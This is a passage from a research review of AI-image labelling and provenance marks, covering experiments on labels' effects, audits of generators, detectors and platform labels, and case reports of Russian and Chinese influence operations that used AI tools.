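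Other experiments found no clear effect. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested 1,018 people from a representative Dutch sample in April 2025. They used Grok, the image generator built into X, to make images such as one of the Frisian Islands under water, and wrote false captions about climate change or immigration. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 without a label and 2.84 with an AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

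That difference is a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, close to what Wittenberg and colleagues found in October 2023. With about 250 people in each group, the Dutch experiment would usually have missed an effect that small. It is therefore reasonable evidence that labels don't have a large effect, but only weak evidence that they have none. The Dutch label was also likely to have a stronger effect than a plain AI label, because its text included a warning that the claim was misleading.

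*It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments in which labels on political images led participants to think humans had played less of a part in making them, whether or not AI had made them. The labels didn't make participants find the content less truthful or make them less willing to engage with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for text, using policy messages on subjects such as drug imports and college athletes' pay. Labels should matter more for news photographs, which persuade mainly as evidence that something happened, than for arguments, which can persuade regardless of who wrote them.

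### True stories with AI images

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people viewed political news posts. Labels on AI images lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, distinguished whether a claim was true from whether its picture was AI-generated. Their 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, judged whether posts were true. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

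| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | More correct |
| True claim with an AI image | Fewer correct |
| False claim with a human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim with a human-made image | No clear change |

Labelling AI images made participants only slightly better at rejecting the false claims that came with them. They did so correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one, a difference of about one judgement in 36. Overall, the groups shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference barely reached statistical significance. This pattern suggests that many people took the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true, when it only described the image.

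These results support the objection that labels stigmatise honest uses of AI, such as the charity appeal with an AI illustration. The harm to news is probably small at present. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found so few true posts with suitable AI images that they had to rewrite the captions of false ones, and they note that most news agencies don't yet illustrate articles with realistic AI pictures. The harm would grow if such illustrations became common, unless people also got used to them.

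### Unlabelled images among labelled ones

The concern about missing labels began with fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings more believable, which they called the implied truth effect. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' conversion to a 100-point scale, warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in marked headlines by about 3.2 points and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 1.1. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even when participants are told how the labelling works.

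An AI label means something different from a fact-check warning, so viewers could also interpret its absence differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing each participant in the label groups six AI images, only three of them labelled. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points out of 100. The gain was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 for unlabelled AI images, though the second figure could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two gains differ.

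The participants inferred much less from a missing label than they could have justified. Half of the posts contained AI images, and half of the AI images were labelled, so two-thirds of the unlabelled images were real. Someone who knew these proportions could have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was real by 17 points, from 50% to 67%. The participants didn't know the proportions, and their ratings were not exactly probabilities, but the 2-point rise suggests that most of them gave the missing label little thought.

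The results also suggest roughly when partial labelling would backfire. If a label makes a fake 9 points less credible and the presence of labels makes each unlabelled fake 1 point more credible, labelling makes fakes more credible on average only when fewer than about one in ten carries a label. In the earlier example with invented numbers, marks exposed 19% of fakes, so labels would still help. But those fakes caused only 9% of the harm, so if fakes are weighted by harm, the gain in credibility for unlabelled fakes would slightly outweigh the loss for labelled ones. The estimate is uncertain because the 1-point gain may be zero, and it might shrink if labels were rarer.

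Other direct tests disagree about the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found one, but *It Works When It Works* found almost none overall on unlabelled AI images, which it attributes to two influences that cancel out. Labels implied that the other images were authentic, but they also made people more sceptical by reminding them that fakes were around. If that explanation is right, either influence could be stronger on a real platform. The explanation is less certain than the overall result, because researchers can randomly assign labels but not the thoughts that labels provoke.

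Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the effect in ordinary photographs with false captions, which participants believed more often when other posts carried AI labels. Correct labelling can't prevent this, since the photographs are not AI-generated. Even a mandate with perfect coverage could therefore make an old flood photograph with a new caption more convincing. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for text headlines, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misleading images may work differently from misleading text.

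The group with misplaced labels provides weaker evidence about unlabelled AI fakes. Its members were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw every AI image labelled, but that could be because some fakes lacked a helpful warning. Showing that partial labelling made those fakes more believable would require a comparison with people who saw no labels.

### What a state-linked operation could gain

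Labels on other images would make an unmarked forgery from a state-linked operation more credible only if viewers noticed the labels, saw enough of them to expect one on any AI image, and applied that expectation to the forgery. The experiments give some evidence on each condition, though all of it comes from surveys.

Surveys probably overestimate how often people notice labels. Weikmann and colleagues kept each post on the screen for at least 12 seconds, while people scrolling through social media typically spend only a few seconds on a post. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph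 was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

Researchers know less about how many labels people need to see. Pawelczyk's experiment kept the share of labeled posts fixed at a quarter for the label groups, so the result doesn't show whether one label in a hundred posts would have any effect. With repetition, people might learn to expect labels on AI images, or they might stop noticing them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels had less effect as people saw more of them.

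Experiments on spillover most directly measure the third condition, that viewers apply the expectation to unlabelled images. For unlabelled AI images, the evidence ranges from no clear effect to a small one. These studies also leave out much of what makes propaganda believable. Both Pawelczyk's and Höltervennhoff's teams blurred the account names, but a state-linked operation can post from an account that seems to belong to a local newspaper or a worried resident. Viewers' trust in that account could easily matter more than a missing label.

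The surveys also don't follow people for weeks while they use a platform with labels. It is therefore plausible but unproven that mandates will make state forgeries more credible, and the best available estimate of the gain in credibility is about one point out of 100. An operation that circulates real photographs with false captions may have more to gain, and it doesn't need an image generator.

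### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on camera may want people to believe the real image is fake. In 2019, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this kind of deception. It only works if people know that convincing fakes exist, and every visible AI label reminds them of this.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by dismissing real evidence as fake. Participants learned about a real politician's embarrassing remarks from either text or video. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the evidence as fake. When the scandal was presented as text, these dismissals raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. They didn't consistently make people doubt the scandal, so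 some supporters may have welcomed an excuse.

The dismissals produced no clear gain in support over silence in three of the four comparisons that used video. In the fourth, in November 2022, a statement that blamed political opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. An identical test in February 2021 had found no clear effect. More participants had heard of deepfakes by the second test, but that test also took place just after an election, when partisan feelings may have been stronger.

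In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought familiarity might explain the video result, because participants had found half of the videos somewhat familiar. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, but at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

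An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so it may have lowered the scores by itself. This large difference therefore doesn't show that lying works better than silence. Only about a sixth of the difference was linked to participants' belief that someone had manipulated the video. Still, participants who read the claim were more inclined to think the genuine footage was a deepfake than those who read the apology.

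Neither team tested still photographs, which people may find easier to dismiss than video. The teams also didn't add AI labels, so the experiments can't show whether a mandate would increase or reduce the liar's dividend. A trustworthy camera record would make a real photograph harder to deny, while a false AI label would help a liar deny it. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, false labels on human-made images seemed to push people towards disbelief, but there were too few such images to rule out chance.

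### Other labels and corrections

Labels are popular despite their modest effects. About 76% of Höltervennhoff's participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and The Dais' *Human or AI* cites a 2024 survey that found 82% of Canadians wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes. Researchers have therefore looked for wording that works better.

A label can warn about deception as well as disclose the use of AI. In a December 2023 experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label stating that AI had generated the image and warning that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest drop of any label they tested. If anything, this combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two parts' separate effects. In Germany, Pawelczyk's team found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels, but their "Misleading" label also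 mentioned AI in its smaller text, so the two were fairly similar.

A stronger warning also makes mistakes more harmful. Epstein and colleagues, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people understood "AI Generated" as describing how content was made but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that put "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" on every watermarked image would accuse advertisers and illustrators of deception. It could reserve those labels for images that a fact-checker has examined, but then most fakes would carry no warning during their first hours online.

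*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent to users but didn't affect how much they engaged with the images. A platform could therefore explain that a label describes an image's origin, not its accuracy, without losing much engagement. That explanation might not stop people from rejecting true stories, though, because the implied truth effect persisted after an explanation of the labelling policy.

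Corrections that address the claim itself have had some success. In the Dutch experiment, notes attributed to other users lowered agreement with false claims about immigration from 3.31 to 2.56 on the seven-point scale. Similar notes had no clear effect on climate claims, so the result may depend on the subject. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage that fake scandal videos did to politicians' reputations. Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checks could also remove the gains from falsely calling a true story fake. A provenance mark can help a fact-checker reach a verdict sooner, but these corrections also work for unmarked images.

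A platform could also put "origin unknown" on every picture without a readable mark, to discourage people from treating a missing AI label as proof of authenticity. None of the teams led by Wittenberg, Weikmann, Pawelczyk and Höltervennhoff tested such a label. It would appear on most genuine photographs as well as unmarked fakes, so viewers might soon ignore it or doubt everything. Höltervennhoff and colleagues instead suggest certifying authentic material, as YouTube does when it adds "Captured with a camera" to the description of a video whose signed metadata supports this. Certification could make a true recording harder to dismiss, but it also needs testing, because people may take a certificate of origin as proof that the caption is true.

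## Audits of generators, detection tools and platforms

A mark can warn people only if a generator adds it, a detector finds it and a platform shows it. Journalists and academics have tested all three steps by making pictures with popular tools, running them through the companies' own detectors and posting them on social networks.

### Fifty generators before the duty applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect, so their results serve as a baseline. They chose 40 from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and 10 popular models and apps from Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then read the provider's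 documentation, inspected the files' metadata and ran every watermark detector they could get.

Only 19 of the 50 generators added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures.

| Kind of generator | Tested | Added a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 |
| App that discloses whose model it uses | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
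| App under its own brand, model undisclosed | 15 | 3 |

Companies that train their own models tend to be large and well funded. Several providers that added marks, such as Google and X, also run a search engine or a social network, so they benefit from being able to recognise AI images. A small app doesn't get this benefit, and some of its customers would prefer unmarked images.

Pictures often went unmarked when one company used another's model. OpenAI and Stability AI marked pictures made in their own apps, but developers who used the same models through a programming interface had to add the marking themselves, and most didn't. When these developers did add metadata, it usually differed from the model developer's or didn't name the underlying model. Canva marked pictures it made with a model from Leonardo.Ai, although Leonardo.Ai's own website didn't mark pictures from its in-house model.

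The marks were also weak. Eleven of the 19 generators used metadata without any watermark that the researchers could detect, so a screenshot would have removed the mark. None used both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, a combination the EU's Code of Practice now requires. The number of generators that added marks could be somewhat higher than 19, because the researchers may have missed some secret watermarks. A few generators also had no download button, and saving their pictures another way may have removed the metadata.

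The audit found that 38% of generators marked their images, counting ChatGPT and an obscure phone app equally. Because ChatGPT makes far more pictures, the share of AI images that carried marks was probably much higher.

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) reports that 18% of the generators it audited had visible labels on deepfakes, while its preprint reports 8%. Both figures fit the same results. The lower one matches the four generators that always put a visible label on the picture, and the higher one adds five that did so only if the user chose it or had not paid for a subscription. A label that disappears when the user pays mainly advertises the paid version, and someone deceiving people for profit can remove it for very little money.

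### Stronger marks from the largest companies

Nobody has repeated the full audit, but a smaller test in September 2026 shows how some of the largest providers have changed. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible logo.

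Nine of the ten tools therefore added machine-readable marks, up from eight of the ten comparable generators in the baseline. More importantly, four of the five companies in both tests had adopted stronger kinds of marks for their images.

| Company | Marks found in the baseline | Marks found in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Watermark, ordinary metadata | Watermark, signed metadata |
| OpenAI | Signed metadata | Watermark, signed metadata |
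| Runway | Signed metadata | Watermark, signed metadata |
| xAI | Ordinary metadata | Signed metadata |
| Adobe | Signed metadata | Signed metadata |

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark on 19 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the watermark is a backup for images that lose their metadata. OpenAI applies it to images from both ChatGPT and its API. An app that uses OpenAI's image model should therefore pass on the watermark without any work by the app's developer, which closes one of the gaps in the baseline.

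It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the law caused. In its May announcement, OpenAI described the watermark as part of provenance work that began in 2024 and didn't mention a legal duty. But when it extended marking to text in October, it did so only in the EU and said this was to comply with the AI Act. The law clearly affected text marking and may have affected the timing of image marking.

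The September test came before the EU's grace period for existing systems ended on 2 December. It also left out the small apps that did worst in the baseline and so had the most to change. Only three of the 40 providers found through Google and Apple were based in the EU, so EU regulators will often have to enforce the rules against companies abroad.

### Detectors that miss their own company's images

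California's law and the EU's Code both require providers to offer a free detection tool. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detectors of 13 companies and ran 243 tests. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney, and some that mainly make synthetic voices, music or video presenters.

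Seven of the 13 companies had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the six detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator. These images are the easiest to recognise because the same company designs both the mark and the tool that reads it.

Indicator considered the missing detectors an apparent breach of the law. The case is clearer in California, where the duty applied at once, than in the EU, where existing systems had until December. Only the 82 companies that had signed the relevant section of the EU's Code had promised to build a detector. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports roughly 190 signatories, but that figure may include organisations that signed only the section on visible labels. California has since made compliance easier by letting providers rely on another company's qualifying tool.

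One of the new detectors often failed on cropped pictures. In July, Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image, and Meta's detector recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, as The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal. But people often crop pictures before posting them, without meaning to remove a mark.

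SynthID held up much better in Google's laboratory tests, but it also fails sometimes. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports that its staff saw Google's detector miss an AI-generated picture that had been photographed on a screen (EBU, 2026).

Fact-checkers can use Google's detector more easily than in 2025, when Google limited it to trusted testers. Anyone can now upload a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether AI made it. The EBU described this check as limited to Google's own output, but in the September test Rijsbosch and colleagues also used Gemini to find SynthID in images from OpenAI and Runway. If more companies adopt SynthID, newsrooms will have fewer separate detectors to try.

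Not every chatbot can check for marks. In a New York Times test, published in The Star as *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake picture it had made moments earlier. OpenAI launched a dedicated verification tool two months later. If that tool finds neither signed metadata nor a watermark, it gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's tools made the image. Withholding a verdict is right, but it leaves fact-checkers without an answer on the pictures that are hardest to judge.

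Journalists have found these faults with small samples and their own methods. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that Article 50 doesn't require companies to test their marks under a shared protocol or to allow independent audits. A company can therefore publish a detector that works on unaltered files but fails on cropped ones, and users may learn of the failure only from journalists.

### Open-weight models and the sites that host them

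Hugging Face lets visitors try many models by typing a prompt on the model's page. In the baseline audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues used this feature to test five of the site's most downloaded image models: three versions of Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev and a modified version of FLUX.1-dev. None of them marked its images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include watermarking software with some of their models, but it evidently didn't run when people used the models through Hugging Face.

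The same software did leave watermarks in pictures from some commercial apps. Nine apps and websites in the audit disclosed that they used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, or models derived from them. Only three of the nine produced pictures with the watermark, and only some of their pictures had it. Their operators didn't mention the watermark anywhere, and had probably copied the developers' code with it switched on without thinking about it. Marking by default can therefore work without the operator's help.

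Black Forest Labs' later FLUX.2 code leaves watermarking to the user. The September test covered only hosted tools, so it does not show the default settings of Qwen-Image-2.1, H3-Image or the other leading open-weight models of 2026.

Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that regulators should pay more attention to model developers, because many apps depend on models from a few companies. If those companies built durable watermarks into their models, an app's images would be marked unless its operator removed the watermark. That would probably help with careless operators, who seem to account for many of the unmarked apps, but it would do less about determined ones.

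#### California's wider rule

California's AI Transparency Act now covers many of the small generators that did badly in the baseline. On 30 September 2026, the amendment SB 1000 removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, with immediate effect (*California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California must now add the hidden disclosure to its images, as far as technically feasible. SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label.

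The change will also make it harder for model-hosting sites to argue that the hosting rule of January 2027 leaves out small developers' unmarked models, since those developers now have to add disclosures too. The Build, a blog for software engineers, warned before SB 1000 passed that the change could extend the hosting rule to non-compliant weights from anyone in the world.

The phrase "technically feasible" could still exempt most open-weight models. The Act requires a disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, but people who have the weights can alter the model itself. The Build argues that either the feasibility clause exempts open-weight models or publishing them in California becomes illegal. A court could adopt an interpretation between these two, such as requiring developers to include the best available watermark and keep it on by default, but the Act doesn't spell one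 out.

Lobbying is the best-documented response from hosting sites so far. In June 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Mozilla in asking for amendments to the draft. They objected that it would make developers revoke licences, although open-source licences are meant to be permanent. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how such licences work and that the AI systems in question weren't free software.

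The final law partly addresses the objection. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system to break the rules, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee doesn't report having done either, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. Providers have no duty to monitor licensees, so an anonymous person who downloads a model and disables its watermark will rarely be contacted.

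The Build predicted that hosting sites would respond to the January rule by using automatic filters, blocking visitors from California or requiring uploaders to declare their models compliant. Requiring a declaration would be the cheapest option and might prompt honest developers to add a watermark, but an uploader who wants to spread an unmarked model can falsely declare it compliant.

### Labels on social networks

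*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined platforms' published rules and found nine platforms that said they looked for embedded marks. Indicator has twice tested five of them: Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

Indicator posted AI images and videos 516 times for an audit it published in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

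Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their nine images and eight videos to three platforms and only the videos to YouTube, then checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 | Images only, September 2026 |
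|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 | 8 of 9 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | 4 of 9 |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, but Instagram's own improvements may not explain all of it. The September files came from a wider range of generators, and some generators had improved their marks in the meantime. Indicator found in March that results depended partly on the device used to upload the file. The other platforms' September figures are too small to show a trend.

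In the September test, 52 of the 59 uploads carried a machine-readable mark, and the platforms labelled 34 of those, or 65%. That rate is somewhat higher than the 50% assumed for reading marks in the earlier table of invented numbers. It is a best case, because the researchers uploaded files straight from the generator, before anyone had cropped, edited or reposted them.

Platforms didn't treat all marks alike. All four labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled signed files from xAI and Google but missed those from OpenAI and Runway. X missed signed files from Adobe and ByteDance's CapCut. The platforms may trust different signers, or they may look for particular companies' marks instead of any mark that follows the C2PA standard. In either case, a small company could comply fully with the law and platforms might still ignore its marks.

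Files from the Chinese generators Kling and HappyHorse carried an "AIGC" metadata field, which appears to be the implicit label that China's Measures require. The platforms labelled only four of the 11 uploads with this field, compared with 30 of the other 41 marked uploads. Some images therefore still carry China's label outside the country, but the platforms that receive them often don't read it.

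The formats used by American companies caused similar problems in March. Meta marked images from its chatbot with a metadata field maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) rather than with Content Credentials. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise them, according to the IPTC. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did label everything made with OpenAI's models.

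Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read provenance data but sometimes use it only internally, without telling viewers. A platform could, for instance, use the data to recommend an image less often, and auditors would not notice. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to tap once or twice to find them.

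#### Marks after upload

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their files from the platforms where they could. Most of the metadata marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect the marks they looked for. This is good evidence for the EU Code's decision to require a watermark as well as signed metadata. An image marked only with metadata may get a label on the first platform but reach the next with no mark left to detect.

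TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, in both the metadata and a C2PA record. Other platforms could do the same.

Indicator and Rijsbosch's team posted only AI-generated files, so their tests don't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. A platform that labelled every post would score 100%. Among the platforms whose rules *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal against a false label, so such labels would also be hard to correct.

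### Deepfakes already in circulation

Test uploads measure how platforms treat files from known generators. To see how platforms treat deepfakes posted by other people, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for words such as "war", "disaster", "migrants" and "politician", and for words about AI. Three researchers checked a random sample of 500 posts against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake.

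Researchers identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts found with keywords about politics, disasters and other risks. Only 14 (33%) had an AI label from the platform or the person who posted them. With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The median view count was 160,000 across all deepfakes in the sample with known counts.

The labelling rate was generally much higher for posts found with words such as "madewithai". People who write that in a caption aren't trying to hide their use of AI, and they are more likely to label their posts and less likely to remove a mark. The difference is consistent with displacement and deliberate removal, though it could also arise if platforms' software reads captions. Platform rules also leave gaps. Instagram requires users to label realistic AI video and audio but not images, and X doesn't require users to label AI content.

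A rough calculation suggests that about 30% to 50% of the 43 deepfakes still had a readable mark when someone posted them. The higher estimate assumes that platforms labelled 65% of marked posts, as they did in the upload test, and that all 14 labels came from marks. Users add around 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and if the same was true here, the estimate falls to about 30%. The 45% implied by the invented numbers for casual hoaxers therefore looks reasonable or slightly optimistic.

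The calculation is based on a handful of posts. Most were probably videos, and many appeared before the EU's duty applied. The researchers also didn't know which generator had made each deepfake. An unlabelled one could have come from an open-weight model, from a hosted app that added no mark, or from ChatGPT, with the mark lost when someone took a screenshot. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can't tell the causes apart by counting labels.

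The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs. Three people with long experience of AI content found no clear signs in five posts that platforms had labeled as AI. Those labels show marks at their most useful, because a mark in the file doesn't become harder to read as the picture becomes more realistic.

#### The tools auditors leave out

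Auditors mostly choose generators that are easy to find. The baseline used generators from the top search results, and Indicator and WITNESS chose companies whose sites had more than a million monthly users. The prompts are mostly harmless. For the September uploads, the researchers asked each tool for an image of a person walking down the street and posted the files unaltered from an account with no history.

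A fraud ring can choose an app that adds no mark, alter the picture before posting it and use an account that people already trust. Audits are therefore likely to overstate how often platforms label deceptive images, even when their results are accurate for ordinary ones. If OpenAI or Google improves its marking, the share of marked images in an audit rises, but this has no effect on someone who has already switched to another tool.

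Auditors could narrow this gap by testing apps that advertise unmarked images, or by including popular fine-tuned models from hosting sites. They would still miss a model that a contractor has adapted and keeps on a private server, because they would have no access to it.

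## Case reports of state-linked image campaigns

Investigators sometimes identify the people behind a campaign and learn which tools they used, even though auditors can't test a generator on a contractor's private server. AI companies, security firms and research groups publish these findings as threat reports. Naming the image generator is often the hardest part. A provider's account records are the best evidence, and a readable mark is almost as good. Without either, investigators depend on traces the operators carelessly left behind, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, or on an uncertain estimate from a forensic detector.

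### Flux images in Operation Overload

The Operation Overload campaign has impersonated news organisations since 2023 to spread false stories, mainly about Ukraine. Microsoft and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, are among several groups that consider it aligned with the Russian government. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) describes altered audio and images that impersonate experts. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 180 people and institutions whose identities the campaign has used.

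CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, studied the campaign with Reset Tech, a London nonprofit. Gilbert's WIRED article, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, reports that they found 230 pieces of content from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the eight months to May 2025. Monthly output therefore rose almost fourfold, from about 19 pieces to 73. Most of the later pieces involved AI. Still pictures were a minority, since 367 of the 587 pieces were videos and the rest included QR codes and fake websites.

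Some of the pictures supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. Sightengine, a forensic detector, gave a 99% likelihood that several of the campaign's images came from Black Forest Labs' Flux models. The researchers then wrote prompts that produced pictures in a very similar style.

This result connects a state-aligned campaign to a family of models that includes open-weight ones, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 99% is the detector's confidence in its own answer, and detectors can be wrong even when their confidence is high. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors, including Sightengine. The detectors called real photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 judgements (13%). The test was small, and the detectors only had to judge whether AI had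 made each image. Identifying the particular model is harder, because different models can produce similar pictures from similar prompts.

Even if the operators used Flux, they may not have run it themselves. They could have used Black Forest Labs' own interface, a website that runs the company's models, or a downloaded copy. Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech told WIRED that the images her team reviewed had no metadata, while Black Forest Labs told the magazine that its safeguards include provenance metadata. Both can be true if platforms stripped the metadata, and the images could still have had a watermark.

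The operators seem at least as likely to have made the images on a free website as on a private server. Atanasova saw no sign of custom tools and thought they used generators that anyone can access. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested apps that used models from Black Forest Labs or Stability AI, most of the apps added no watermark. The operators could therefore have obtained unmarked images without trying to avoid marks.

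The reach figures cover the whole campaign. More than 600 Telegram channels shared its content, as did bot accounts on X and Bluesky. Videos from 13 TikTok accounts drew three million views before TikTok demoted the accounts.

The campaign also sends its fakes to fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 such emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024. The operators apparently want news outlets to publish the fakes, even with the word "FAKE" across them, so they have little reason to fear a watermark. But marks would hinder the campaign's other aim, wasting fact-checkers' time, because a newsroom could dismiss a marked image in seconds instead of investigating it for an afternoon.

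### CopyCop's private servers

The evidence that a government has paid for self-hosted AI is much stronger for CopyCop, another Russian network, though it concerns text, not images. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one network and counts at least 300 new websites between January and September 2025. Most imitate news outlets, and some imitate political parties or fact-checkers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU helps pay for the servers that run Dougan's language models.

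Several clues point to uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3:

- Some articles still contained the model's replies to its operators, including one that gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
- A website linked to Dougan hosted a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
- A French television interview with Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models.
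- Dougan told a Moscow roundtable about using an uncensored Llama model and asking TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train it on.

Dougan complained that Western models are biased against Russia's point of view. If that is why the network runs its own models, a provenance mandate would not drive its operators away from hosted services, because they had already left.

Self-hosting made CopyCop's work less reliable. Changes that stop a model from refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's models sometimes failed to produce articles in the required format. The operators published some of these failures by mistake, which helped investigators identify the models.

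Hardware would not be an obstacle to making images in the same way. The Llama models that were probably used have eight billion parameters, and a server that can run one could probably also run FLUX 3 Image Klein.

CopyCop reaches more people than most such networks. The Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale rates influence operations from one, for content that stays within a single community, to six, for content that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach three or four and have reached five. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), describes minimal engagement with CopyCop's own posts. It also cites VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, which found that CopyCop had very high visibility. These findings can all be true if sympathetic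 influencers bring in most of the audience.

### Hosted Western tools

Chinese operations have used image generators from American companies. In August 2025 Graphika exposed Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that was very likely based in China. The network republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN while hiding their origin. An image address in one site's source code suggested that OpenAI's DALL·E had made the site's logo. Some of the network's thumbnails still had CGTN's logo.

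Investigators didn't need a provenance mark to find these traces. A mark would have added little, because synthetic logos don't misrepresent an event and many honest websites use them.

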